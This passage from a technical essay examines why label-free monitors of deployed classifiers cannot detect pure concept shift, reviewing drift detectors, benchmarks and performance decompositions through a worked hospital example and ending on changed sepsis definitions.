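The bracket is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. Before the change, 8% of all patients were flagged in error and 4% were ill but not flagged. If the flagged share doubled, a flagged patient would get a weight of 2 and any other patient 0.75, so the estimated error would be 2 · 8% + 0.75 · 4% = 19%, which is correct. The weights exist only if every type of new input also occurs in the old data.

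Under pure concept shift, P_new(x) equals P_old(x), so every weight is 1. The estimate is then the old error rate, 12%, and the new patients add no information. Weights estimated from samples will scatter around 1, so the error estimate will vary a little from month to month for reasons unrelated to the disease.

Label-shift estimation instead re-weights by outcome, with w(y) = P_new(y) / P_old(y). The operator infers the new outcome rates from the share of flags, as in the earlier example with high and low test results. The model flagged 75% of ill patients and about 9.5% of healthy ones, so if π is the new share of ill patients,

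share flagged = 0.75π + 0.095(1 − π)

In the earlier example of a label shift, the flags fell from 200 to 161. Solving for π gives the correct value of 10%, and the estimated accuracy is 0.1 · 0.75 + 0.9 · 0.905, or about 89%. After the concept shift, 20% of patients are still flagged, so the estimated π is 16% and the estimated accuracy is 88%, although the true share of ill patients is again 10%.

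A better estimator that used all the inputs would do no better. Under label shift, P(X) is a mixture of the inputs of ill and healthy patients. If P(X) hasn't changed, then

(π_new − π_old) · (P(x | ill) − P(x | healthy)) = 0 for every x

If ill and healthy patients differ at all in their inputs, the second factor is nonzero for some x, so π can't have changed. With three or more outcomes, the groups' input distributions must be linearly independent, not just different from each other.

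Label shift usually changes P(Y|X) as well. When label shift reduced the share of patients with the disease to 10%, the share of flagged patients who were ill fell from 60% to 47%. This counts as a concept shift, and the estimator handles it correctly because the number of flags also changes. Label-shift methods can therefore measure some concept shifts, but only those that change the inputs in the way label shift does.

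When the assumption holds, the statistics are reliable. *Efficient Inference under Label Shift in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2025) simulated data with label shift and estimated the mean and variance of the unseen outcomes. Over 1,000 runs, its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time. For a competing estimator, which the paper calls shift-dependent, one reported coverage rate was 22%.

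### Labels and a few features

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2022), in *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift*, propose a weaker assumption, sparse joint shift. Under this assumption, the labels and at most m of the d features may shift together in any way, but the distribution of the remaining features, given the label and the shifted features, stays the same. Their example is a model that predicts which customers will leave a company. Two years later, the rate of leaving has risen in some states and fallen in others, but within each state, customers who leave look as they did before. Each state therefore needs its own label-shift correction instead of a single national one.

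The SEES estimator searches for weights w(x, y) that depend on the label and at most m features and that make the re-weighted old inputs match the new ones. It then applies those weights to the old errors. On real datasets with natural shifts, it reduced the error in estimated performance by up to 66% compared with standard approaches.

Chen and colleagues also prove when the answer is unique. Two explanations that attribute the shift to different features have to be distinguished using the features that neither one includes, so the distributions of those remaining features must differ enough between outcomes (their densities must be linearly independent). If m is more than half of d, there may be no such features, and the guarantee no longer holds.

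When the inputs are unchanged, uniqueness produces the wrong answer for the thousand patients. The old joint distribution matches the new inputs exactly, and it trivially satisfies the assumption because it involves no shift. If only one distribution can satisfy both conditions, it must be the old one, so all the weights are 1. According to the paper, identical feature distributions should give an estimated performance change of zero, although the real change can be arbitrarily large.

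### Disagreement between models

Some methods raise an alarm instead of estimating accuracy. D3M, short for Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring, comes from Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels*. The idea is to look for other models that fit the old data about as well as the deployed one but give different answers on the new inputs. If there are many, the old data don't settle what the right answers are. It works in three steps:

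1. **Train.** The network's last layer is Bayesian, so it gives a distribution over possible outputs for each input. The deployed model predicts from the average.
2. **Calibrate.** The monitor repeatedly draws batches of old cases, samples many sets of answers for each batch and records the highest rate of disagreement with the deployed model.
3. **Deploy.** It computes the same maximum for a batch of new cases and raises an alarm if the result is above the 1 − α quantile of the recorded values.

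D3M samples answers from the model's own probabilities after rescaling them with a temperature that the operator tunes. At a temperature of 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged, a sampled answer would differ from the deployed model's with a probability of one minus the model's confidence. The average disagreement for the thousand patients would then be 12% both before and after the change. Another temperature would give a different rate, but it would also be the same in both months. With α at 10%, D3M raises an alarm in 10% of batches both before and after the change.

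The theoretical guarantee is narrower than the title suggests. It covers deterioration caused by a change in the distribution of the inputs, for an idealised version of D3M and yes-or-no outcomes that the inputs fully determine. It also assumes that the rule linking inputs to outcomes is the same in training and deployment, which excludes concept shift. Under these assumptions, the idealised monitor detects a harmful shift with high probability if it has enough cases and the maximum disagreement is higher on the new inputs than on the old. If the maximum isn't higher, Nguyen and colleagues prove that the detection rate is only on the order of α.

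They measure the severity of a shift as

ξ = TV − 2η

where TV is the total variation distance between the old and the new inputs, and η can't be negative. If the inputs haven't changed, TV is zero and ξ can't be positive, so by this definition the thousand patients have not undergone a deteriorating shift. The theorem that limits false alarms then applies, and it keeps the alarm rate close to α while half the correct flags disappear.

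Even when the inputs do change, the paper doesn't establish that a shift that increases disagreement is harmful. Its lemma on this point applies only if disagreement rises by at least 2(κ + ε), where κ is an upper limit on TV. But a change in inputs can raise the disagreement rate between two fixed classifiers by at most TV, so the condition is never met.

The experiments are more encouraging. With batches of 50 cases and α at 10%, D3M detected 99% of harmful shifts on microscope images from different hospitals, 74% on the newly collected CIFAR-10 photographs and 69% on heart disease records, though the last figure varied widely between runs. On records from internal medicine wards, accuracy barely changed over time and D3M raised few alarms. It did raise alarms when a model trained on patients aged 18 to 52 was applied to other age groups. In all of these tests, the inputs also changed when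 a harmful shift occurred.

### Models that predict errors

*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) describes a monitor that uses a second model to predict the first model's errors. Predicting errors can be easier than the original task, because it may be enough to recognise the groups that the first model handles badly. The method uses old labelled cases to choose a cut-off above which a predicted error counts as high, then tracks the share of new cases above it. The monitor raises an alarm when that share has risen by more than chance would explain.

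The guarantee against false alarms assumes that the share of cases marked as high-error but actually low-error doesn't rise after deployment. In the experiments, this was true about half the time, and the violations were small, often below one percentage point.

For the thousand patients, the assumption holds and the monitor still misses the change. Suppose the second model marks the flagged patients. Before the change, it marks 20% of all patients, including 12% the first model was right about. The method subtracts the 12% from the 20% to get a lower limit of 8% for patients who are marked and whom the first model got wrong. After the change, the true figure is 14%, but the second model still marks 20% and the method still subtracts the old 12%. The lower limit stays at 8%, which is valid but doesn't show the change. The calibration step allows at most 20% of marked cases to be wrongly marked,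 so it would reject this second model, but a more precise one would also mark the same patients in both months.

Liu and colleagues' own method, which is related, learns from the model's raw outputs on old labelled cases how likely each prediction is to be correct. One version was off by only 1.0 and 1.2 points on the two sets of Amazon reviews, but by 6.6 on corrupted CIFAR-100 photographs, where ATC was off by 3.9. Since this method also uses a frozen model's outputs, its estimate for the thousand patients wouldn't change either.

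Amoukou and colleagues created thousands of shifts by leaving subgroups out of the training data and bringing them back later. Their monitor detected 83% of the harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. They then compared it with Detectron, an earlier disagreement method, on health survey data. With the largest batches, Detectron detected 98% of harmful shifts and their monitor detected 74%, but 60% of Detectron's alarms were false, compared with 4% of their monitor's. Detectron also raised alarms on 1,126 of 1,700 pre-shift batches of 100 cases each. A properly calibrated test would rarely do that, so part of the difference may be due to how they set Detectron up.

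Their last test used US census records. They trained one income model per state on 2014 data and applied it to the other states and later years. The monitor detected 48% of the harmful shifts, and about 2% of its alarms were false. Any increase in error counted as harmful, so some of the missed shifts were probably tiny. Others may have been concept shifts, in which people with the same recorded attributes had different incomes in another state, but the paper doesn't separate the two.

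## Experiments that change the labels and leave the inputs alone

The tests of D3M and of Amoukou and colleagues' monitor used shifts that changed the inputs. To test a monitor on pure concept shift, a researcher can take real records, choose a date, and change only the outcomes after that date. The researcher then knows exactly when the shift happened and how large it was.

If the monitor never reads labels, the researcher also knows the result in advance. Changing the labels affects neither the inputs nor a frozen model's outputs, so every reading stays exactly the same, without even the chance variation that fresh cases would bring. Such an experiment can expose a bug, such as a default flag included by mistake among the monitored features, and it can show how large a failure can occur while the monitor reads zero. But because the design guarantees that zero, it adds nothing about concept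 shift to what the two-worlds argument already proved.

### Flipped defaults in eleven years of loans

Solozobov ran this experiment on 1,370,742 loans that the US online lender Lending Club made between 2008 and 2018. A logistic regression learned from the 2008 loans and then scored every later year without refitting. Four monitors ran on each year: the PSI of the scores, the PSI of the features, the entropy of the predictions and a KS statistic on the model's confidence. Besides the unaltered loans, Solozobov prepared three altered versions of the later years:

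- **Noise:** random noise on income, debt-to-income ratio and use of revolving credit, growing from 0.3 standard deviations of each feature in 2009 to 2 from 2013 on.
- **Noise and flipped labels:** the same noise, plus the opposite default label for 2% of loans in 2009, rising to 20%.
- **Flipped labels only:** the opposite default label for 3% of loans in 2009, rising to 25%, with no noise.

The readings for 2013 were:

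| Loans from 2013 | Score PSI | Feature PSI | Entropy | Confidence KS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 1.029 | 1.890 | 0.765 | 0.406 |
| Noise | 1.211 | 1.944 | 0.736 | 0.380 |
| Noise and 20% flipped | 1.211 | 1.944 | 0.736 | 0.380 |
| 25% flipped only | 1.029 | 1.890 | 0.765 | 0.406 |

Over the ten years, the noise raised the feature PSI by up to 1.839 and the score PSI by up to 0.921. Flipping labels did not change any reading in any year. In 2013, 16% of the loans defaulted. If the 25% of labels that were flipped were chosen at random, the new default rate would be 0.75 · 16% + 0.25 · 84% = 33%, so defaults would have roughly doubled without changing the monitor readings.

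Solozobov calls this a "structural verification", which is fair. In a companion study of fraud, Solozobov reports the same zeros for 590,540 online payments. The second dataset adds little, since any dataset would have produced them. Both studies are single-author preprints.

The feature PSI of the unaltered loans was already 0.506 in 2009, twice the alarm threshold of 0.25, because Lending Club's borrowers and lending standards kept changing. From 2012 on, all four monitors were above their thresholds on these loans and the combined alert score stayed at its maximum, so an operator would have had a critical alert in 2013 whether or not a quarter of the labels had flipped.

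Solozobov's further conclusion that the raw readings reliably separate the injected noise from the natural drift is too strong. In 2013, noise of two standard deviations on three features moved the feature PSI from 1.890 to 1.944 and lowered the entropy and confidence readings, which makes alarms less likely. In at least one year the feature PSI did not change. The comparison also requires the same year's loans with and without the noise, and a lender has only one version, as Solozobov acknowledges. Part of the difficulty comes from keeping a 2008 model in service for a decade, which Solozobov describes as a stress test. A lender that refitted its model regularly would start each comparison from a lower baseline.

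### Relabelled photographs

*Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (Sanderink, 2026), another single-author preprint, applies the same monitoring rule to two kinds of shift. Most of the paper is about ranking stocks, for which it proposes an early signal based on partly realised returns, but its cleanest test uses CIFAR-10 photographs.

An image classifier reached 93.88% accuracy on the clean test photographs. A second model predicted the classifier's loss on each image, a penalty that grows when the classifier gives the true label a low probability. The monitor averaged these predicted losses over a batch of 10,000 images. For the first kind of shift, Sanderink used a public collection of 95 corrupted copies of the test set, one batch for each of 19 types of corruption at five severities. A batch counted as broken if its true loss was more than twice the loss on clean images,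 and 78 of the 95 were broken. The average predicted loss separated broken from intact batches with an AUROC of 0.955.

Sanderink kept the 10,000 clean photographs and relabelled them in 95 different ways. The true loss ranged from 0.458, its value on the clean test set, to 16.260. The average predicted loss was the same every time, so its AUROC was exactly 0.500, a result Sanderink calls "mechanically guaranteed".

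Seven other label-free methods went through the same two tests, this time with batch accuracy as the target. They included average confidence, ATC, entropy and the disagreement between two models, the signal that Solozobov expects to reveal concept drift. All seven scored 0.998 or 0.999 on the corrupted batches and 0.500 on the relabelled ones. A comparison method that used the true errors scored 1.000 on both tests.

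The corrupted batches show how well these methods can do when the inputs carry evidence of the damage, which the proofs don't settle. The methods ranked the batches almost perfectly, but their estimates of accuracy were much worse because the classifier was overconfident. The mean error was 22.6 points for average confidence and 6.1 for ATC. An AUROC near 1 on this test therefore means that a monitor can distinguish a bad batch from a worse one, but an operator needs more than that to decide whether a model is still fit for use.

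### Benchmarks that compare detectors

A fairer use of relabelling is to compare detectors that read labels with detectors that don't. Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, did this in a peer-reviewed conference paper. They took seven real datasets and shuffled each one to remove any drift it already contained. Then they introduced an artificial change at a random point and repeated this 50 times for each dataset and type of change. The types were:

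- **Class swap:** cases of one class get the label of another, and their features stay the same.
- **Class thinning:** some cases of one class disappear from the stream.
- **Feature permutation:** the columns of features trade places.
- **Feature filtering:** cases above the median of one feature disappear.

The table gives the average ranks for sudden changes of four of the 14 detectors compared, where 1 is best. The ranks are based on F1, which here combines the share of alarms that were correct with the share of changes detected.

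| Detector | What it reads | Class swap | Class thinning | Feature permutation | Feature filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEED | The model's errors | 1.1 | 3.9 | 2.7 | 4.4 |
| ABCD | The model's errors | 3.6 | 8.0 | 3.9 | 8.1 |
| ABCD(X) | Features | 13.1 | 13.1 | 1.0 | 12.7 |
| STUDD | How well a second model imitates the first | 9.6 | 9.9 | 6.8 | 6.4 |

ABCD and ABCD(X) are the same algorithm applied to different data, so they make the cleanest comparison. On class swaps, ABCD(X) ranks 13.1, while ABCD, which uses the model's errors and therefore needs labels, ranks 3.6. ABCD(X) could not have detected the swaps, but its rank on the permutations shows that the algorithm itself works.

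ABCD(X)'s ranks on the other two changes are harder to explain. Cerqueira and colleagues attribute the weakness of label-free detectors on both class changes to the fact that they can't observe the target variable. That explains the results on class swaps, but thinning out a class is a label shift, which changes the mixture of inputs. Feature filtering removes about half the range of a feature, and ABCD(X) still came close to last. So a label-free detector needs evidence in the inputs, but a particular detector may still miss it.

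STUDD did better on class swaps than three detectors that monitor the classifier's errors. This apparent conflict with the proofs likely arises because the benchmark's classifier keeps learning from each new case and its label. After a swap, the classifier's predictions start to change, and STUDD could detect this by comparing them with a second model's predictions. In that case, STUDD gets label information indirectly through the classifier, and would lose it if an operator froze the model. The benchmark also supplies every label immediately after the prediction, so the ranks of the error-monitoring detectors reflect their best case, as the paper acknowledges.

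The other peer-reviewed benchmark, *A benchmark and survey of fully unsupervised concept drift detectors* (Lukats, Zielinski and colleagues, 2024), contains only label-free detectors. It reviews ten algorithms and tests seven of them on eleven real data streams, leaving out three that were too slow or depended on chance. It recommends three detectors, and which one is best depends on the metric. Solozobov cites it for the finding that these detectors pick up a change in P(Y|X) only when the inputs also change.

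Real streams avoid the artificiality of swapped labels, but Cerqueira and colleagues point out that we usually don't know when a real stream drifted. Researchers therefore often check whether retraining after an alarm improves predictions. The result then depends on both the detector's quality and the model's ability to adapt.

One of the three recommended detectors, the Discriminative Drift Detector or D3 (unrelated to D3M), trains a classifier to distinguish old inputs from new ones. *What Changed?* (Oda, 2026), a single-author preprint, tested a detector of this type on artificial streams of 20,000 cases with a change halfway, running each ten times. The detector found every covariate shift within about 1,000 cases and raised no false alarms, but it missed every pure concept shift. On one of the concept-shift streams, a model left alone ended with an accuracy of 60.4%, and retraining raised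 this to 86.2%. On the covariate-shift stream, retraining used 2,000 labels and raised accuracy by 0.2 points.

Oda's own monitor separates the two kinds of change. Let Z record whether a case comes from the old or the recent data. Mutual information, written I, measures how much one quantity reveals about another, and it splits as follows:

I(Z; X, Y) = I(Z; X) + I(Z; Y | X)

The first term on the right is the change in the inputs, which the monitor can estimate without labels. The second is zero exactly when P(Y|X) has not changed for inputs that occur in both periods. This is the condition in Hinder and colleagues' Theorem 1, with Z in place of the date. In 40 test runs the monitor had no false alarms and no misses, but Oda chose the streams, and 40 clean runs are still compatible with a true error rate of about 9%.

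Oda also delayed the labels. With immediate labels, the monitor detected a concept shift after about 1,300 cases. When labels arrived 1,000 cases late, detection took 2,300 cases, and when they arrived 2,000 late, it took 3,300. For this monitor, each case of delay in the labels delayed the alarm by one case. Detection of covariate shift did not slow down.

Labels don't guarantee detection either. The preprint *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle, 2026) tests ten detectors on 16 datasets. All ten use a classifier's errors, so the benchmark doesn't cover label-free monitoring. On one artificial stream with gradual concept shifts, three common detectors missed between 20% and 80% of the changes, depending on the detector and the classifier. One of them, DDM, missed 40% with a standard decision tree and 80% with an adaptive one, perhaps because a model that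 recovers quickly makes few extra errors. This fits Hinder and colleagues' proof that error-based detectors can't catch every real drift without false alarms.

Iovine and colleagues also explain why scores from different benchmarks are hard to compare. Lukats and colleagues found problems with two popular metrics. One of them, the Mean Time Ratio, divides the average time between false alarms by the average time to detection, then multiplies the result by the share of changes detected. It is undefined for a detector with fewer than two false alarms, so it can't score the detectors that raise the fewest.

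### When some of the inputs change too

Experiments can teach us something about label-free monitors when concept shift comes with a change in the inputs, because the proofs leave the result open in that case. Tan, Shih and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels*, a preprint from American Express, call this "mixture drift" and say that a monitor without labels can detect it. They are right, but the monitor detects only the change in the inputs. The simulations of their basic test draw 100 features and shift their means, variances or correlations, and include no outcomes.

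In Solozobov's loan experiment, the score PSI was 1.211 both with no labels flipped and with 20% flipped, so the size of the alarm depended only on the noise.

The same thing happens with the thousand patients if the mix changes slightly. Suppose the flagged share rises from 20% to 22%, and a monitor tests it against the old 20% at the 5% level.

| Change | Accuracy | Chance of an alarm, 1,000 patients | Chance of an alarm, 10,000 patients |
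|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged share rises to 22% | 87.3% | 36% | over 99% |
| Flagged share rises to 22% and the risk of flagged patients falls to 30% | 80.7% | 36% | over 99% |
| Only the risk of flagged patients falls to 30% | 82.0% | 5% | 5% |

The alarm is equally likely to go off whether a change lowers accuracy by less than one point or by seven points. Someone has to check the diagnoses of some flagged patients to tell these two cases apart.

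Some experiments make label-free monitors look better than this because the same cause changes the inputs and worsens the model's predictions. Sanderink sorted image corruptions into those that leave the correct label unchanged and those that may alter it, and calls the second group concept shift. The average predicted loss tracked the true loss about equally well in both groups, with rank correlations of 0.904 and 0.931. But every corruption changes the pixels, and a more severe one generally changes them more and does more harm, which helps the monitor.

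Solozobov's noise has a similar link built in. The preprint labels that version covariate shift but concedes that adding noise to the features while keeping the labels also changes P(Y|X). The effect can be large. If a feature follows a bell curve, the risk rises in a straight line with it, and the noise has a standard deviation σ times the feature's own, then the slope of the risk against the recorded value shrinks by a factor of

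1 / (1 + σ²)

At σ = 2, the noisy income predicts differences in risk only a fifth as well as the original. Adding noise therefore causes a concept shift as well as changing the inputs, and the feature PSI responds because the amount of noise determines the size of both changes.

Outside constructed experiments, the inputs and their relation to the labels can change together for physical reasons. Oda applied the two-term measure to a public stream of insect data, recorded under a controlled temperature profile, and found that all five documented changes involved both. The input term, which has a maximum of about 0.69, was between 0.26 and 0.31, and the label term was between 0.13 and 0.24. A label-free monitor would have had substantial input changes to detect, because temperature affected the measurements as well as their relation to the labels. Revising a diagnostic definition has no comparable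 effect on a patient's laboratory values.

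## How often real shifts leave the inputs unchanged

One objection to this argument, suggested by Oda's insect data, is that real causes rarely change only one thing. A recession makes the same borrowers riskier, but it also changes who applies for a loan. If nearly every real concept shift changes the inputs too, a sensitive monitor will detect it, and the blind spot matters only in proofs and in experiments with altered labels.

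P(X) probably changes at least slightly over a year in any hospital or bank. But when P(Y|X) changes at the same time, the change in inputs can account for very little of the model's drop in performance. Researchers can measure how much it accounts for if they have labels from before and after the shift.

### Splitting a drop in accuracy

In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) divide a model's loss of performance into a part due to changes in P(X) and a part due to changes in P(Y|X). They isolate the second part by comparing the model's error rate on the same inputs before and after the shift. Like Hinder and colleagues' definition of real drift, this comparison applies only to inputs that occur in both periods.

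Cai and colleagues therefore make the comparison on a shared distribution S, which gives an input a high weight only if it is common in both periods:

S(x) ∝ P_old(x) · P_new(x) / (P_old(x) + P_new(x))

The method trains a classifier to distinguish old inputs from new ones and gives the most weight to inputs that the classifier can't confidently identify as either. The change in error then splits into three steps, each changing either the inputs or the error rates.

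Suppose the share of the thousand patients who are flagged rises from 20% to 40%, and in the same month the risk among flagged patients falls from 60% to 30%. The model's error rate then rises from 40% to 70% on flagged patients and stays at 5% on the others.

| Step | Share flagged | Error rate on flagged patients | Overall error | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20% | 40% | 12.0% | |
| Move to the shared inputs | 28% | 40% | 14.8% | +2.8 (inputs) |
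| Switch to the new error rates | 28% | 70% | 23.2% | +8.4 (concept shift) |
| Move to the new inputs | 40% | 70% | 31.0% | +7.8 (inputs) |

The concept shift accounts for 8.4 of the 19 points, or 44%. That figure is partly a convention, because the last step uses the new error rates. Some of what that step assigns to the inputs exists only because flagged patients had already become harder to predict. Without the fall in risk, doubling the flagged share would have accounted for 7 points instead of 10.6. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the division between the two input steps can be somewhat arbitrary, and they list other possible shared distributions, which would put the concept shift's share at 39% or 47% in this example.

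If the inputs don't change, S equals both the old and the new input distribution, so both input steps are zero. The original six-point drop for the thousand patients is then entirely due to the concept shift.

In one test, Cai and colleagues trained a model to predict employment from West Virginia census records, deliberately leaving out education. Its accuracy was 70% in West Virginia and 61% in Maryland. Education affects employment and differs between the two states, and their method correctly attributed a substantial part of the drop to P(Y|X). When they added education and refitted the model on West Virginia data, its accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%. As with the treatment field, the concept shift depended on what the records contained.

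### Natural shifts in census and traffic data

In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) applied this method to real differences between places and years. They used five datasets, three from the US census and two on traffic, and trained 22 algorithms in more than 86,000 configurations. Most of the drop in accuracy usually came from the concept shift. The table shows the seven shifts they examined most closely. The drop and its split are for XGBoost, a widely used method that combines many decision trees. R² measures how well a configuration's accuracy on the old data predicts its accuracy on the new data, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly).

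| Shift | Outcome | Drop in accuracy (points) | Due to concept shift | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City to Bogotá | Taxi ride of 30 minutes or more | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| California to Puerto Rico | Income of $50,000 or more | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Mississippi to Hawaii | Change of address | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Nebraska to Louisiana | Public health insurance | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| California to Oregon | Severe traffic accident | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
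| New York, 2010 to 2017 | Public health insurance | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Younger to older people (constructed) | Income of $50,000 or more | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

The R² column matters to an operator who has no new labels and must choose between models by their old accuracy. Old accuracy was a good guide in the last two rows, where the inputs explained most of the drop, but a poor one in several others.

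The overall share is large, but the exact figures are less clear. The introduction reports 169 pairs of old and new data with a drop of more than 8 points, and attributes 80% of these drops mainly to concept shift. A later passage gives 87.2%. No whole number of pairs out of 169 comes to 87.2%, so the second figure probably describes a smaller set. The paper also gives 169 as the number of all possible pairs, which fits its list of states, cities and years. But that list includes the New York pair, which had a drop of only 6.4 points, so the two descriptions of the 169 pairs conflict.

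Comparisons between years are the most relevant to a model that stays in use in one place, and Liu and colleagues report that only shifts over time involved prominent changes in the inputs. If the 169 pairs are the full list, only three compare different years. Moving a model from California to Puerto Rico changes both the economy and the main language, a much bigger change than most models face from one year to the next. The datasets contain no medical records, and Liu and colleagues note that other fields may show different types of shift.

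The answer also depends on the comparison chosen. Liu and colleagues examined five common benchmarks that train a model on one demographic group and test it on another, such as white men and then non-white women. The model made nearly as few errors on the second group as the best model of its type could, so P(Y|X) was largely the same in both groups.

The same four researchers later extended the study in *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023, last revised in August 2025), which covers eight datasets, 172 pairs and 45 methods. They again found that concept shift was the most common kind, and that algorithms designed to be robust to shifts did no better than ordinary ones. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) covers 7,650 shifts, but all of them are between places.

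*Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (Cheng, Jia and colleagues, 2025), from a separate group, used nine datasets from two existing benchmarks, one of them by Liu and colleagues. Both XGBoost and TabPFN v2, a neural network pre-trained on synthetic tables, were more accurate under covariate shift than under concept shift. This fits the earlier results, but the study didn't measure how common concept shift is, and the difference may partly reflect how hard the datasets are.

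None of these studies estimates q, the fraction of concept shifts in which the inputs also move. The inputs did move in some of the cases where concept shift did most of the harm. For California and Puerto Rico, 11% of the drop came from the inputs, and that part would be zero if the inputs were the same. So the objection is right that real shifts usually leave a trace in the inputs, but most of the loss in these comparisons came from concept shift, which that trace doesn't measure.

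### When a change in the outcome reaches the inputs

Some inputs cause the outcome and others are effects of it. In *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective*, Barboza, Barddal and colleagues (2026) use this distinction to work out when a concept shift should also change the distribution of the inputs. If the process that produces the outcome changes, and no recorded input is an effect of the outcome, P(Y|X) changes and P(X) stays the same. If some recorded inputs are effects of the outcome, P(X) may change too.

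In some prediction problems, the outcome can't affect the inputs. For example, a borrower fills in a loan application before any default. A recession may still change who applies, but that is a separate effect. In other problems the outcome causes the inputs, as when a doctor diagnoses a disease from its symptoms.

Suppose the hospital also records fever, which the model doesn't use, and 90% of ill patients and 30% of healthy ones have it. When the number of ill patients per 1,000 falls from 160 to 100, the number with a fever falls from 396 to 360. The PSI for this field is about 0.006, far below the usual alarm thresholds. A test of the share of patients with a fever, at the 5% level, would detect the change about 65% of the time with 1,000 patients and almost always with 10,000.

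But a mild flu season that lowered the fever rate among healthy patients from 30% to about 26% would also result in 360 patients with a fever, without making the model any worse. And a revised definition of the disease wouldn't change the fever rate.

### Detectors that watch the decision boundary

Even when the inputs change, most changes may be irrelevant to a given model. Sethi and Kantardzic (2017), in *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data*, show the same shift in the data ruining one classifier and leaving another unaffected. Their method, MD3, therefore ignores most of the input space and tracks margin density, the share of cases that fall where the classifier is unsure:

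margin density = cases in the uncertain region / all cases

Some classifiers, such as support vector machines, have an explicit margin around the boundary between their two answers. For classifiers without one, Sethi and Kantardzic train several models on different subsets of the features and treat disagreement between them as uncertainty. They tested their drift detector, MD3, on six datasets with artificially induced drift and four from cybersecurity. They report that it raised far fewer false alarms than detectors that monitor the features, and performed comparably to a detector with every label.

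Margin density suits cybersecurity. An attacker who wants to get past a filter has to make malicious messages look more like harmless ones, which moves them towards the boundary, and some are likely to land in the uncertain region. The inputs and the harm then change for the same reason. Sethi and Kantardzic claim that margin density can "vicariously track changes to P(Y|X)" and could replace detection with labels, but this holds only if the inputs change. Under pure concept shift they don't, so margin density stays the same, as does every other label-free measure.

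STUDD, the student-teacher detector from the benchmark above, relies on a similar link. Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2021) train a second model, the student, to reproduce the first model's predictions. After deployment, they pass the disagreements between the two models to a standard error-based detector, which needs no outcome labels because the first model's predictions replace them. The student learned to imitate the first model on the old inputs, so it tends to disagree with it more often on unfamiliar ones. It is also likely to disagree near the first model's decision boundary, where a small difference between the models changes the answer.

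On 19 data streams, STUDD was competitive with other detectors and raised alarms more conservatively. Cerqueira and colleagues hypothesise that a change in P(Y|X) will disturb the agreement between its two models, but they acknowledge that a detector without labels can use only P(X). The hypothesis can hold only when P(X) changes too, because two frozen models disagree exactly as often as before if only P(Y|X) changes.

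### The size of the change and the size of the harm

An alarm from one of these detectors is a good reason to check some labels, but a larger reading doesn't mean the model is worse. In the benchmark that shifts from white men to non-white women, a monitor tracking sex and race would find no overlap between the two groups, yet the model transferred well.

The satellite-image experiment by Cai and colleagues shows that a smaller change in the features a monitor tracks doesn't have to mean better accuracy on new data. They trained networks to classify land use on images from before 2013 and tested them on images from 2016 onwards. One network was also trained to produce similar internal features for old and new images. This reduced the part of the accuracy drop due to changes in the features, but increased the part due to changes in the link between features and labels. A monitor tracking those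 features would have had less change to detect, but the network was no more accurate on the new images than an ordinary one.

For the thousand patients, even the direction of the change in accuracy is uncertain. If the flagged share doubles to 40%, the accuracy estimated from average confidence is 81%, which is correct only if the risks stayed the same. If the risk of flagged patients has fallen to 30%, the true accuracy is 69%. If it has risen to 90%, the true accuracy is 93%, which is better than before the shift. The inputs, the scores and the margin density are the same in all three cases.

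An operator who has labels for several earlier shifts can narrow this range by checking how the monitor's readings related to the losses and using that to interpret the next alarm. This works as long as the next shift has the same kind of cause. Labels from past summers could help if heat distorts an insect sensor in much the same way every year, but there would be no earlier labels for a shift caused by a new treatment.

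## Revised diagnostic criteria, tested by re-labelling the same patients

Earlier labels can help with a revised disease definition, though not with a new treatment, because an analyst can often work out how the new definition would have labelled old patients. The analyst applies both definitions to the same records and compares the same predictions with each set of labels. The inputs and predictions are identical, so any difference in measured performance comes from the labels.

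As in the experiments with flipped defaults and relabelled photographs, the design guarantees that a label-free monitor gives the same reading both times. But Solozobov chose how many defaults to flip, whereas here a committee of clinicians decided which patients would count as ill. Re-labelling therefore shows how large a concept shift a real revision can cause, but not whether the inputs would also change in a hospital that adopted the revision. For example, doctors may order a blood test more often because the new criteria require it, and the model may use that test as an input.

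### What the definitions of sepsis require

Sepsis, a dangerous reaction to an infection, is the condition for which researchers have most often applied more than one definition to the same patients. Singer, Deutschman and colleagues note in *The Third International Consensus Definitions for Sepsis and Septic Shock (Sepsis-3)* (2016) that sepsis has no gold-standard test. The current criteria therefore determine who gets the label, and a committee can change them.

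| Definition | Patients | What it requires besides a known or suspected infection |
|---|---|---|
| SIRS-based sepsis (1991) | Adults | At least two of: temperature above 38°C or below 36°C; pulse above 90; more than 20 breaths a minute or low carbon dioxide in the blood; an abnormal white cell count |
| Sepsis-3 (2016) | Adults | A rise of at least 2 points in the SOFA score because of the infection |
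| International consensus (2005) | Children | SIRS, in a version for children |
| Phoenix (2024) | Children | A Phoenix score of at least 2 |

SOFA gives up to four points for each of six organ systems: lungs, blood clotting, liver, circulation, nervous system and kidneys. The Phoenix score covers only lungs, circulation, clotting and nervous system. The older adult scheme had a separate category, severe sepsis, for sepsis with organ failure, which Sepsis-3 made redundant. A 2001 revision, usually called Sepsis-2, lengthened the list of diagnostic signs but kept the basic idea.

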